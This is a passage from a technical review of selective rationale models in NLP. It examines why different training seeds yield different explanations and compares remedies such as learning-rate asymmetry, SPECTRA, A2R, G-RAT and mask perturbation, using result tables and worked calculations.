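None of these models samples masks or has a second network that could trap it. Different seeds can therefore lead to different solutions without either of the causes in the previous two sections. However, the studies measure behaviour on altered or unusual inputs, so they support the redundancy explanation for rationale models only by analogy.

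### What redundancy cannot explain

Redundancy cannot explain why some runs perform worse. An empty rationale gives the predictor no information about the label, so it is never as good as a useful one. Redundancy also cannot explain the failed MultiRC seed or the 2016 design's worst run on SST, because both scored well below the other runs.

Collapse to the whole text is a slightly different case because the problem is how the length penalty is set. The whole text is always sufficient, so if the penalty is weak enough, selecting everything can score almost as well as selecting a few words.

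### Two predictions

If redundancy is the cause, runs that disagree should be equally accurate, but small differences in test scores can be luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. Across runs, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on unlimited test data. Two runs whose test accuracies differ by a point may therefore be equally good.

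Each run's rationale should also be sufficient for a separately trained predictor. That predictor can't be trained on the same run's rationales, because it could then learn any code hidden in the selection. If it is trained on full texts instead, it may do badly on short fragments even when they contain good evidence.

Holvoet's seeds 11 and 15 on FEVER meet the first condition, because they were equally accurate in validation, but not the second, because the separate BERT model could use only one run's rationales. Similarly, Carter and colleagues compared two types of network that predicted aroma almost equally well and found that words sufficient for one were typically insufficient for the other. This could be because the networks had different designs, so it is weaker evidence about runs that differ only in the seed.

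Rationales made of correlated words can pass both tests, because a separate predictor can learn the same correlation. Researchers would need texts that break the correlation, such as reviews of beers that taste good and smell bad, to tell these rationales apart from harmlessly redundant ones.

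## Poor tuning as the cause

Noisy gradients, interlocking and redundant evidence come from the design of rationale models or from the data. Another possibility is that researchers have often trained these models with badly chosen settings. The most important settings are the penalty weights λ₁ and λ₂ and the learning rates, which control how far each update moves each network's weights.

Runs that differ only in the seed have the same settings, so bad settings alone can't explain why their explanations differ. But bad settings can make the outcome depend more on the seed. If every run would select the whole text under a slightly weaker length penalty and nothing under a slightly stronger one, small random differences early in training may determine which of these a given run selects.

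### A search over two penalty weights

Jain and colleagues searched for good penalty weights for the 2016 design. For a text of *L* words and a target share *d*, their penalty on a mask *z* is

$$\lambda_1\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\|z\|}{L}-d\Big)+\lambda_2\,\frac{\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|}{L-1}$$

The first term is zero until the selection exceeds the target length, and the second is the usual penalty on fragmentation.

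The search consisted of 20 runs, with λ₁ between 0.01 and 1 and λ₂ equal to 0, 0.5, 1 or 2. In many cases, the model never reached the target length and selected either the entire text or nothing.

A weak length penalty can leave the whole text selected. Suppose the target is to select 20% of the text, and the prediction loss is 0.35 with the whole text and 0.40 with the best fifth of it. If λ₁ is 0.01, the penalty for selecting everything is only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, so the whole text has the lower total loss. If λ₁ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.08, and the short rationale has the lower total loss.

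Early in training, the predictor does no better than chance, whichever words it receives. A strong penalty on the number of selected words is a problem at this stage because dropping words lowers the penalty without making the predictions worse. The original 2016 objective continues to favor dropping words until none are left.

In the version by Jain and colleagues, the length penalty stops at the target, but the fragmentation penalty can still empty the mask. Suppose an untrained generator selects each word independently with the same probability *p*. Two neighbouring mask entries then differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so in a long text the average penalty is about

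$$\lambda_1\max(0,\,p-d)+2\lambda_2\,p(1-p)$$

The second term is zero when the generator selects everything or nothing. With λ₁ at 0.1 and λ₂ at 1, the total penalty peaks at *p* = 0.525. A generator that starts at *p* = 0.55 therefore moves towards selecting the whole text, while one that starts at 0.50 moves towards selecting nothing and passes the 20% target without stopping.

With these weights, two seeds could lead to opposite kinds of collapse. The calculation applies only before the predictor has learned anything, because once the predictor is useful, training pushes the generator to keep some words and drop others. But it shows how a setting and a seed can together cause a failure.

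Jain and colleagues ran each setting only once in their search, so they couldn't distinguish a bad setting from an unlucky seed. They kept the setting with the best validation F1 of the 20 runs, and that score may be partly luck. A setting that works only with some seeds could explain the 2016 design's wide range of scores on SST.

### Is the need for tuning itself the defect?

Jointly trained models need a hyperparameter search, which FRESH doesn't. Jain and colleagues consider the time and energy this search takes a drawback of the method, and they had to repeat it when they changed the target rationale length. Guerreiro and Martins also found the search cumbersome.

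This is a fair criticism for anyone who has to use the method. If a model works only after a search that must be repeated for each dataset and length, most users will sometimes get a bad model. But to explain why results differ between seeds, we need to know whether there are good settings, however hard to find, at which different seeds give similar results.

### Which network should learn more slowly

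In *FR* (2022), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained the 2016 design on the beer aroma reviews with 25 pairs of learning rates. The table shows the token F1 for each pair, with rates in thousandths.

| Generator's rate | Predictor 0.10 | Predictor 0.25 | Predictor 0.50 | Predictor 0.75 | Predictor 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.591 | 0.526 | 0.481 |
| 0.75 | 0.721 | 0.676 | 0.585 | 0.581 | 0.505 |
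| 0.50 | 0.729 | 0.648 | 0.557 | 0.545 | 0.505 |
| 0.25 | 0.554 | 0.460 | 0.415 | 0.490 | 0.473 |
| 0.10 | 0.469 | 0.390 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.345 |

The predictor should learn more slowly than the generator. Token F1 averages 0.63 when the predictor has the lower learning rate, 0.51 when the rates are equal, and 0.45 when the predictor has the higher rate. The best score comes from a predictor rate one fifth of the generator's, and the worst from a rate ten times the generator's.

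Liu and colleagues argue that a fast predictor overfits to whatever the untrained generator happens to select. In their example, the generator at first selects a dash from a negative review, and the predictor learns to treat dashes as a sign of a negative label. A slower predictor gives the generator time to try other words first. The tuning and interlocking explanations therefore partly overlap, because the learning rates affect how quickly the predictor specialises.

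The grid has one score per pair and no spread over seeds, and aroma scores can vary a lot from seed to seed. Twenty-five scores drawn at random with the standard deviation from *Breaking Free from MMI* (0.104) would typically span about 0.41. The grid's scores span 0.384, so random variation alone could explain their range.

The pattern is much harder to attribute to chance. The slowest predictor has the best score in all five rows, which would happen in about one in 3,000 grids if the scores were pure noise.

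The grid also casts doubt on how much of a new method's advantage comes from its design. Liu and colleagues propose a model in which the generator and predictor share most of their weights, so that neither can run ahead of the other. It has a token F1 of 0.734 on aroma, compared with 0.581 for the 2016 design. That baseline score equals the best score in the grid with equal rates. With unequal rates, the unmodified 2016 design reaches 0.729, so tuning alone closes almost the entire gap. (The 0.729 is the best of 25 scores, so it may be somewhat lucky.)

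### The argument from smoothness

In a follow-up paper, *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) turn the slower predictor into a method. They justify it by the predictor's smoothness, which they measure with the Lipschitz constant. This is the largest ratio of a change in the predictor's output to the change in input that caused it. When it is small, similar rationales always get similar predictions.

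Suppose the predictor's output is the probability of a positive label. It reads a rationale *Z*ᵢ from a negative review, with an error of εᵢ, and a rationale *Z*ⱼ from a positive review, with an error of εⱼ. Its two outputs then differ by 1 − εᵢ − εⱼ. If the Lipschitz constant is *L*_c and the distance between the rationales is *d*(*Z*ᵢ, *Z*ⱼ), it follows that

$$d(Z_i,Z_j)\ \ge\ \frac{1-\varepsilon_i-\varepsilon_j}{L_c}$$

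When both errors are 0.1, the rationales must be at least 0.4 apart if the Lipschitz constant is 2, but only 0.04 apart if it is 20. A smooth predictor can therefore be accurate only if the generator selects clearly different text from positive and negative reviews, while a steep one can be accurate even if the selections differ only by a dash.

Liu and colleagues then assume that rationales far enough apart are probably informative. In hotel reviews, they found that the words people had marked in positive and negative reviews were much further apart on average than randomly selected words. But this doesn't show that all distant rationales are informative. A generator could select "brown" from every positive review and "the" from every negative one, and these rationales might be far apart without being evidence of anything.

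The step from smoothness to learning rates is weaker. Rearranging the inequality gives

$$\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon_j\ \ge\ 1-L_c\,d(Z_i,Z_j)$$

Training can lower the errors by increasing either the steepness or the distance. Liu and colleagues say that the product of the two cannot exceed 1, so a slow predictor leaves more of the increase to the generator, which controls the distance. But the inequality allows larger products. If the product is 3, the inequality only requires the errors to add up to at least −2, which is always true. The predictor can keep getting steeper after its predictions are correct.

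The experiments support the connection better than the derivation does. With the generator's learning rate fixed, the measured constant grew extremely fast when the predictor's rate was higher and stayed much smaller when the predictor's rate was lower. Liu and colleagues also limited the predictor's steepness directly, without changing the learning rates. This raised token F1 from 0.732 to 0.767 on appearance, from 0.649 to 0.685 on aroma and from 0.615 to 0.639 on palate, but lowered accuracy on all three.

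### What a slower predictor achieves

Liu and colleagues set the predictor's learning rate by multiplying the generator's rate by the share of the text the generator selects. If the generator selects 15% of the words, the predictor's rate is 15% of the generator's. They offer this rule as a heuristic, reasoning that a network that receives only part of the text should learn more slowly.

| Reviews | Token F1, equal rates | Token F1, slower predictor | Accuracy, equal rates | Accuracy, slower predictor |
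|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 0.732 | 0.845 | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| Beer, aroma | 0.649 | 0.773 | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| Beer, palate | 0.615 | 0.674 | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| Hotel, location | 0.471 | 0.570 | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Hotel, service | 0.335 | 0.472 | 97.5% | 96.0% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 0.316 | 0.418 | 96.0% | 97.0% |

Giving the predictor a lower learning rate raises token F1 on all six datasets, with larger gains for pre-trained networks. On the appearance reviews, the 2016 design built on BERT had a token F1 of only 0.147 with equal learning rates and 0.850 with a slower predictor. Annotators marked 18.5% of the text, so 0.147 is no better than selecting words at random. Jain and colleagues list a single learning rate for their BERT version of the 2016 design, so equal rates may partly explain why it did poorly in their comparison.

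A slower predictor also makes the other settings matter less. Liu and colleagues tried five learning rates for the generator at each of five ratios. The table gives the lowest and highest token F1.

| Reviews | Predictor 5 times as fast | Equal rates | Predictor 5, 10 or 15 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.354–0.625 | 0.618–0.732 | 0.719–0.804 |
| Aroma | 0.377–0.554 | 0.439–0.649 | 0.656–0.782 |
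| Palate | 0.091–0.571 | 0.407–0.614 | 0.537–0.664 |

The last column has the narrowest range in every row, even though it covers 15 combinations and the others only five. But a slower predictor made almost no difference on appearance when the generator's rate was at its highest.

The paper gives one score for each combination, so these results don't show how much scores vary between seeds. The closest thing to a repeat is a set of five equal-rate settings on aroma that appear in both the 2022 and 2023 papers. Their scores differ by 0.03 to 0.07, although details other than the seed may also have changed.

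Liu and colleagues got more encouraging results when they repeated a test by Yu and colleagues that uses deliberately bad starting weights. They produced these weights with 20 training passes on first sentences alone. With a predictor that learned more slowly, joint training still reached a token F1 of 0.768 on aroma and 0.610 on palate. The sentence-selecting version that Yu and colleagues tested had reached only 0.110 on aroma and stayed close to zero on palate.

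This recovery is a little surprising, since a predictor that learns slowly should also be slow to unlearn its bad start. Perhaps the fast generator selects better text that the predictor can already use. Either way, a method that recovers from such an extreme start should be less sensitive to the ordinary differences between seeds.

### One method, two very different scores

HardKuma's two very different average scores on SST show how much the set-up can matter. The set-ups differed in more than the tuning and the test-time rule:

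| | Jain and colleagues | Guerreiro and Martins |
|---|---|---|
| HardKuma's score (range) | 0.60 (0.58–0.62) | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) |
| Same type of network on full text | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Settings | Initial values from the original code | Tuned by hand |
| Selection at test time | Highest-scoring span, 20% of the text | HardKuma's own rule, about 15% of the text |
| Networks | BERT, with only the top two layers trained | LSTM, with fixed word vectors |
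| Training | 20 passes, keeping the best on validation data | Full number of passes, with no early stopping |

LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word, do worse than BERT on the full sentences. Yet HardKuma scored only 0.03 below the full text with LSTMs, compared with 0.30 below with BERT. Guerreiro and Martins's models also selected less text, so longer rationales don't explain the higher score.

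HardKuma is meant to avoid a search over penalty weights. Bastings and colleagues choose a target length, and training adjusts the weight to meet it. The weight rises while the generator selects too much and falls while it selects too little. Jain and colleagues therefore did not run this search for HardKuma.

But the automatic adjustment has its own settings, which Guerreiro and Martins found needed careful tuning on each dataset. The default settings were also chosen for another model and task, since the original code was written for different networks and Bastings and colleagues used five sentiment labels instead of two.

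The test-time rule probably accounts for some of the difference. HardKuma's rule sets each word's mask to 0 or 1 if that is the most likely value, and to the average if a value in between is most likely. Guerreiro and Martins found that HardKuma did poorly when they instead kept a fixed number of words or a fixed span.

Jain and colleagues suggest another cause. HardKuma sets the vectors of the words it drops to zero, which may disrupt BERT, especially when its lower layers can't adapt. If so, no choice of penalty settings would have fixed the problem. No experiment changes these factors one at a time.

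In the poor set-up, all five seeds scored between 0.58 and 0.62, so a bad set-up can lower every run's score without making the runs disagree. Careful tuning also did not remove the disagreement everywhere. Guerreiro and Martins report that some seeds still produced empty rationales, and HardKuma's token F1 on the beer reviews varied widely between seeds.

### Training the predictor on full texts first

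To prevent collapse, Carton and colleagues use what they call an engineering trick: they train the predictor on full texts before joint training begins. The predictor can then use the words it reads from the start of joint training, so dropping useful words immediately raises the prediction loss, which counteracts the length penalty.

They say the trick "appears to mitigate" collapse, but they don't compare results with and without it. The trick also doesn't guarantee a good rationale. Their label-only model on MultiRC hadn't collapsed, but its precision was 18.5%, hardly better than picking words at random, since annotators had marked about 15% of the text.

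### Tuning without human rationales

The scores in the learning-rate grids measure agreement with words that humans marked. Most people who train a rationale model have no such markings for their own data, so they would have to choose settings by accuracy on held-out texts.

Selecting models by accuracy alone can favour collapse, because a model that reads the whole text usually predicts best. Guerreiro and Martins turned off early stopping for HardKuma because stopping at the best validation score often favoured models that selected almost all of the text. Checking the length of the rationales can reveal this failure without human annotation.

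Choosing among models with rationales of a sensible length is harder. On MultiRC, Carton and colleagues' label-only model had an accuracy of 67.2% and a token F1 of 0.222, while a version that also learned from human-marked words had 67.0% and 0.465. On the hotel service reviews, selecting by accuracy would favour equal learning rates (97.5% against 96.0%), although the slower predictor had much better rationales. The accuracy difference was three of the 200 test reviews.

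In a more extreme example from the 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues first trained the generator to signal the label by whether it selected the first word of a palate review. They stopped this training at four different levels of success, then trained both networks of the 2016 design jointly.

| How often the signal matched the label before joint training | Accuracy after joint training | Token F1 after joint training |
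|---|---|---|
| 63.1% | 87.2% | 0.439 |
| 66.6% | 83.9% | 0.427 |
| 71.3% | 84.1% | 0.108 |
| 75.5% | 87.6% | 0.088 |

Someone choosing a model by accuracy would pick the last one, which has the worst rationales. Few ordinary runs would start with such a strong code. Also, 785 of the 805 test reviews are positive, so this accuracy mostly measures how well the models recognise positive reviews. But a predictor that has learned a code can still score well on held-out texts, because the generator applies the same code to them.

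Choosing models by held-out performance can work when the best evidence for the label is also what human annotators would mark. Bastings and colleagues chose their models by validation loss, and annotators had marked 98.1% of the words HardKuma selected for appearance. But the beer reviews they used had less correlated ratings, so fewer misleading words predicted the label.

Researchers often take the target length from human annotations. Jain and colleagues used the average length of the human rationales when a dataset had them, and 20% of the text when it didn't. The rule for slowing the predictor is easier to apply to new data because it needs only the share of text selected. However, Liu and colleagues tested it only on beer and hotel reviews.

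## What happens when one suspected cause is removed

Researchers have built rationale models that draw no random masks, train their parts separately or give the predictor more text to learn from. If one of these changes removes the cause of the instability, runs with different seeds should select more similar words. A higher average score wouldn't show this, because every run could improve by the same amount and still select different words.

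### Selecting words without random masks

SPECTRA computes the mask directly from the scores that the generator gives to the words. In slightly simplified form, the mask is the solution to

$$\hat z=\arg\max_{z}\ \sum_i s_i z_i+r\sum_i z_i z_{i+1}-\tfrac12\|z\|^2\qquad\text{with } 0\le z_i\le 1\ \text{ and }\ \sum_i z_i\le B$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of word *i*, *r* is a bonus for keeping neighbouring words together, and *B* is the largest number of words the model may keep. The squared term makes the mask change gradually as the scores change.

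Suppose three words have scores of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1, *r* is 0 and *B* is 1. The mask is then 0.85, 0.15 and 0. If the first score rises to 1.3, the mask becomes 0.90, 0.10 and 0. No sampling is involved, so the gradient is exact. At test time, Guerreiro and Martins divide the scores by 0.001, which changes the mask to 1, 0 and 0.

SPECTRA was compared with the sampling methods and with two kinds of sparse attention, sparsemax and fusedmax. Fusedmax adds a penalty for differences in weight between neighbouring words, to favour unbroken phrases. Neither sparsemax nor fusedmax has a setting that controls the length of the rationale.

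The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest task scores across five seeds. The 2016 design uses its top-scoring words as rationales.

| Method | Draws masks in training? | SST | AGNews | IMDB | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on full text | No | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 2016 design, score function | Yes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 2016 design, Gumbel-Softmax | Yes | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
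| HardKuma | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Sparsemax | No | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Fusedmax | No | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| SPECTRA | No | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

SPECTRA's scores vary about as little as an ordinary classifier's, as the noise explanation predicts. But HardKuma's scores are almost as steady even though it samples masks. Fusedmax doesn't sample masks, yet its scores on the hotel reviews vary more than those of the 2016 design with the score-function estimator.

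The two versions of the 2016 design were also tested with a length limit that wasn't used in training, while SPECTRA uses the same limit in both. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of SPECTRA's steadiness comes from exact gradients and how much from avoiding this mismatch.

(HardKuma's printed scores contain an error. Its AGNews mean is 0.90 with a range of 0.87 to 0.88, and its IMDB mean is 0.87 with a range of 0.90 to 0.91. Each mean fits the other dataset's range, so the two ranges are probably swapped. Both are 0.01 wide, so the table is right either way.)

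A second experiment in the same paper suggests an even smaller role for sampling. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the rationale is a set of links between words in the two sentences. Across three seeds, a model that added random noise to the link scores got 0.84 to 0.85 on SNLI and 0.72 to 0.73 on MNLI, two standard datasets. The models without noise had equally narrow ranges. Random selection in training therefore doesn't always make task scores unstable, although the model with noise did not use the noisier score-function estimator.

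### The same accuracy from 14% or 100% of the words

Task scores can stay steady while the rationales vary. This table gives means over the same five seeds, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Method | Share of words selected, SST | Share of words selected, beer | Token F1, beer | Token F1, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardKuma | 0.15 (0.12–0.19) | 0.08 (0.00–0.17) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
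| Sparsemax | 0.17 (0.13–0.23) | 0.11 (0.09–0.13) | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 0.17 (0.07–0.31) |
| Fusedmax | 0.60 (0.14–1.00) | 0.26 (0.03–0.98) | 0.39 (0.29–0.53) | 0.25 (0.09–0.31) |
| SPECTRA | at most 0.20 | at most 0.10 | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |

Even with exact gradients, one fusedmax run on SST selected all of the words while another selected 14% of them, although all five runs had task scores of 0.81 or 0.82. The longer rationale contains every word of the shorter one, but the span agreement between these two runs is only about 0.25 because the rationales differ so much in length.

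Guerreiro and Martins blame the missing length control. Fusedmax pushes neighbouring words towards equal weights, and if all the weights in a sentence become similar, none is zero, so the model keeps every word. SPECTRA caps the length of its selection, so it can't select the whole text. The cap therefore matters more for this symptom than the absence of sampling.

HardKuma's token F1 of 0.00 on the beer reviews probably also results from a collapse. At least one of its runs selected almost no words, and the paper reports that some seeds produced empty rationales. Two good runs and three nearly empty ones would fit both HardKuma averages for beer, though other combinations would too. The range from 0.00 to 0.90 may therefore reflect collapsed runs rather than five working models selecting different phrases.

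The prediction errors help explain why training so easily produces an empty rationale. All five HardKuma runs had a mean squared error between 0.016 and 0.020 on the beer ratings, including the run that selected almost nothing. The full-text classifier averaged 0.019. Selecting good words can lower the error by only about 0.004 here, so even a small length penalty can make an empty rationale the better choice. This supports the tuning explanation more than the noise explanation.

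SPECTRA has the narrowest range of token F1 on the hotel reviews and a fairly narrow one on beer, but its runs could still select different words. The average beer test review has about 127 words, and according to Yu and colleagues' dataset statistics, annotators marked about 23 of them for appearance. SPECTRA is allowed to select 13. Even if all 13 are marked words, its token F1 is 2 × 13 / (13 + 23) = 0.72. Its average of 0.61 means about 11 of the 13 are marked. Since 23 marked words can include two separate sets of 11, two runs with this score might have no words in common.

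There is also evidence that SPECTRA, which removes sampling, can still select more words than the task needs. When Guerreiro and Martins varied the cap on rationale length with a single seed, the task score on IMDB was 0.891 with either 2% or 20% of the words. Most of the longer rationale therefore didn't improve the score, and another run could select other words instead. On the much shorter sentences of SST, the same change in the cap raised the score from 0.578 to 0.803.

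### Training without a second network

FRESH, which trains its parts separately, had narrower ranges of task scores than the 2016 design on SST and Movies, but not on every dataset. Jain and colleagues did not report how much the spans it selected agreed from one seed to another.

Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper on mask perturbation includes a simpler model without joint training. A single classifier reads the whole text and gives each word an attention weight, and the most heavily weighted words serve as the rationale. The model samples no masks and has no second network that could trap it.

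On four of six datasets, its token F1 still varied more across five seeds than the 2016 design's did. The standard deviation was 0.104 against 0.019 on hotel location and 0.045 against 0.008 on hotel cleanliness. On beer aroma, it varied less, at 0.033 against 0.104.

Rationales can therefore vary between seeds even without joint training. The comparison has a weakness because the attention model rarely found the marked words (its average token F1 on hotel location was 0.190). Its predictions also depend on words outside its top words, so training doesn't force the top words to include the evidence.

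### Giving the predictor more text to learn from

Interlocking requires a predictor that receives only the current selection. To weaken it, Yu and colleagues proposed A2R (attention-to-rationale), which adds a second predictor that receives the whole text, with each sentence weighted by the generator's probability of selecting it. The generator learns through the second predictor, and a penalty keeps the two predictors' outputs close. After training, only the original predictor remains, so the final prediction still depends on the rationale alone.

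An example with two sentences shows why this should help. In the 2016 design, a generator halfway between choosing one sentence and choosing the other sends the predictor only one of them each time, and the same predictor has to work for both. The attention predictor receives both sentences at once. If it is flexible enough, it can undo any nonzero weights, so a mixture is at least as useful as either sentence alone, and the peak that separated the two corners disappears.

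But such a predictor would do equally well with every mixture, so its loss would not push the generator toward the better sentence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that attention alone can settle on the wrong weights. The penalty that ties the two predictors together therefore has to favor the better sentence. If that penalty is too weak, A2R could keep the generator from getting stuck on the worse sentence but still score both sentences equally, and the seed could still determine which one is selected.

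On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised token F1 from 0.659 to 0.700 for aroma and from 0.510 to 0.580 for palate, but hardly changed it for appearance (0.728 to 0.729). Its standard deviations were between 0.004 and 0.008. The paper gives none for the 2016 design, so we can't tell whether the spread fell. A2R also trains the generator without the noisy score-function gradient, which Yu and colleagues list as an advantage. Any improvement could therefore come from less noise, less interlocking or both.

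In folded rationalization, from a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues, the generator and the predictor have separate final layers but share an encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors. The encoder must read the full text for the generator to select a rationale, so the predictor's weights are also trained on words that the current rationale leaves out.

One test varied how many of three encoder layers the two networks shared. Token F1 on hotel cleanliness was 0.094 with no shared layers, 0.340 with only the last layer shared and 0.383 with all three shared. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 97.5% throughout. The paper reports neither the number of seeds nor any spread, so these results show a higher score but not whether explanations varied less from run to run.

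*Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* (Hu and Yu, 2024) proposed G-RAT, which adds a guidance module that is used only during training. The module reads the whole text and learns to predict the label on its own. Early in training, its attention weights guide the generator's choice of words. Later, the predictor learns to match the module's predictions. The module adds random noise to its attention weights so that the generator can't easily use the mask as a code for the label.

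MGR, from a 2023 paper, trains several generators instead of one. Liu and colleagues say it is meant to make collusion less likely. It should also weaken interlocking, because the predictor learns from more than one selection of each text. They did not include MGR in their five-seed comparison, so that comparison doesn't show whether MGR reduces the spread between runs.

The clearest comparison of these remedies reuses the two deliberately bad starting points from earlier tests. Either the predictor has already been trained for 20 passes on first sentences, or the generator already signals the label through the first word. The table gives token F1 after joint training.

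| Bad start | Aspect | 2016 design | A2R | Shared encoder | G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on first sentences | Aroma | 0.110 | 0.463 | 0.706 | 0.727 |
| Predictor trained on first sentences | Palate | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.529 | 0.590 |
| Generator's signal right about 65% of the time | Aroma | 0.459 | not tested | 0.428 | 0.736 |
| Generator's signal right about 65% of the time | Palate | 0.002 | not tested | 0.003 | 0.596 |
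| Generator's signal right about 75% of the time | Aroma | 0.019 | not tested | 0.018 | 0.585 |
| Generator's signal right about 75% of the time | Palate | 0.002 | not tested | 0.002 | 0.011 |

A shared encoder helps a run recover from a badly trained predictor but does not protect against these codes. Interlocking and collusion therefore seem to be separate problems that need different remedies. Liu and colleagues had got better results in their own version of the signal test, where the shared encoder still reached 0.510 on palate with a signal that was correct about 76% of the time. Hu and Yu kept the penalties on length and fragmentation while the generator learned its code, which they consider closer to real training.

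G-RAT withstands a stronger signal than the others, but it also fails on palate once the signal is strong enough, even though its accuracy there is still 82.6%. Each table entry is a single score. A model that recovers from such extreme starts is probably less sensitive to ordinary seeds, but neither paper reports a test of this. G-RAT's guidance module also starts from random weights, so it could lead two runs to select different words.

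### Disturbing the rationale during training

Two other remedies change some of the selected words before the predictor reads them, and both have results over five seeds. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, replace some of the less important words in the rationale with random words from the vocabulary. They measure importance with a standard formula that gives low values to words common across many texts. If a generator signals the label by selecting full stops, this replacement often removes the signal before it reaches the predictor.

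They added this to a version of A2R whose generator and predictor both use BERT. The models in the table's IMDB rows were trained on 40,000 IMDB reviews and tested on the Movies reviews. Rationale F1 is computed over words for the film reviews and over sentences for MultiRC and FEVER, and the ± values are standard deviations.

| Dataset | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, with noise | Rationale F1, no noise | Rationale F1, with noise |
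|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 84.0% ± 2.9 | 85.7% ± 2.7 | 0.364 ± 0.028 | 0.386 ± 0.006 |
| IMDB | 82.4% ± 8.6 | 87.9% ± 1.8 | 0.276 ± 0.030 | 0.333 ± 0.008 |
| IMDB, generator's BERT frozen | 85.0% ± 0.8 | 85.8% ± 1.1 | 0.300 ± 0.005 | 0.305 ± 0.006 |
| MultiRC | 66.1% ± 1.9 | 66.4% ± 0.8 | 0.193 ± 0.018 | 0.238 ± 0.014 |
| FEVER | 82.1% ± 3.2 | 78.2% ± 1.9 | 0.367 ± 0.005 | 0.395 ± 0.025 |

The average rationale score rose in every row. The spread fell sharply on Movies and IMDB when the whole generator could learn, and slightly on MultiRC, but it became five times as large on FEVER. Storek and colleagues warn that injecting noise "sometimes leads to more unpredictable training runs".

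The IMDB results without injected noise count against two of the rival explanations, random mask sampling and interlocking. This model selects the highest-scoring fifth of the words instead of sampling a mask, and its attention predictor is supposed to prevent interlocking, yet its accuracy still had a standard deviation of 8.6 points across five runs. One run about 20 points below four equal ones would produce that figure, so noise injection may have prevented a single failed run rather than made five working runs more consistent.

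Freezing the generator's BERT and training only the layers on top of it reduced the spread just as well. Without any injected noise, the standard deviation of rationale F1 fell from 0.030 to 0.005. A generator that can learn less has fewer ways to fail, including by developing a code. However, the frozen version's average F1 was 0.033 lower than that of the full generator with noise.

A2R's spread was also larger with BERT than in the original paper. On Movies, Yu and colleagues report 0.349 ± 0.005 with a smaller network, compared with 0.364 ± 0.028 for the BERT version.

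Liu and colleagues proposed mask perturbation in 2025. It replaces each selected word, with a probability of 0.3, with an unselected word from the same text. If the generator selects 20 words, the predictor receives about 14 of them and about 6 others.

They also reran noise injection, this time on top of the 2016 design. The table gives token F1 over five seeds.

| Reviews | 2016 design | With noise injection | With mask perturbation |
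|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 0.665 ± 0.021 | 0.668 ± 0.017 | 0.720 ± 0.015 |
| Beer, aroma | 0.658 ± 0.104 | 0.688 ± 0.056 | 0.700 ± 0.031 |
| Beer, palate | 0.512 ± 0.040 | 0.533 ± 0.049 | 0.599 ± 0.047 |
| Hotel, location | 0.526 ± 0.019 | 0.525 ± 0.019 | 0.561 ± 0.004 |
| Hotel, service | 0.468 ± 0.014 | 0.463 ± 0.014 | 0.480 ± 0.006 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 0.356 ± 0.008 | 0.357 ± 0.006 | 0.383 ± 0.007 |

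Perturbation raised the average on all six datasets and lowered the spread on five, most clearly on aroma and hotel location. On palate, it produced the largest gain in the average but slightly increased the spread, so a better average doesn't guarantee closer agreement between seeds. Noise injection had much less effect here than in the original paper. It barely changed most of the averages and clearly reduced the spread only on aroma.

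The aroma result is some evidence against the noise explanation. Perturbation makes the masks more random, so it should have increased the spread if random masks were the main reason that seeds differ. The result fits interlocking better, since perturbation trains the predictor on a wider range of text. It would also fit collusion, because random swaps damage a code carried by the masks.

With BERT, however, perturbation raised the average token F1 on beer appearance from 0.252 to 0.472, but the standard deviation was 0.079, compared with 0.017 for the 2016 design. Liu and colleagues took the 2016 design's figures from another paper, so the two sets of runs may differ in more than the perturbation. If the comparison is fair, the 2016 design was consistently poor, and perturbation produced scores that were higher on average but varied more between runs.

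### What five seeds and borrowed baselines can show

Five runs give only a rough estimate of spread. If two methods had the same true spread and normally distributed scores, their standard deviations over five seeds would still differ by a factor of 3.1 or more in about one comparison in 20. In the perturbation table, only aroma and hotel location show a difference that large. With 20 seeds per method, the factor would be about 1.6.

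Failed runs make the problem worse because they don't follow a normal distribution. If one run in ten fails, a set of five contains no failure 59% of the time. A researcher who compares five runs each of two equally unreliable methods would therefore have about a one in four chance of seeing failures only with the old method, which would make a useless change appear to work.

The baselines are also uncertain. On beer palate, the 2016 design has a token F1 of 0.510 in Yu and colleagues' paper, 0.655 in Liu and colleagues' 2022 paper, 0.506 in the version Hu and Yu trained themselves, and 0.512 in the perturbation paper. These versions differ in their settings, in how much text they select, and in whether they select words or whole sentences. The highest and lowest figures differ by 0.149, which is more than the gain on palate from either A2R or mask perturbation.

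Whether a remedy appears to help can depend on the baseline. G-RAT scored 0.652 on palate, which is 0.146 above the 2016 design as Hu and Yu trained it but 0.003 below the result they copied from the 2022 paper.

Liu and colleagues reduced this problem in their main comparison by tuning the 2016 design first and then using the same settings for perturbation. But they list only one learning rate for each dataset, and results in the earlier learning-rate grid were better with a slower predictor. A better-tuned 2016 design might have had less spread on aroma without perturbation.

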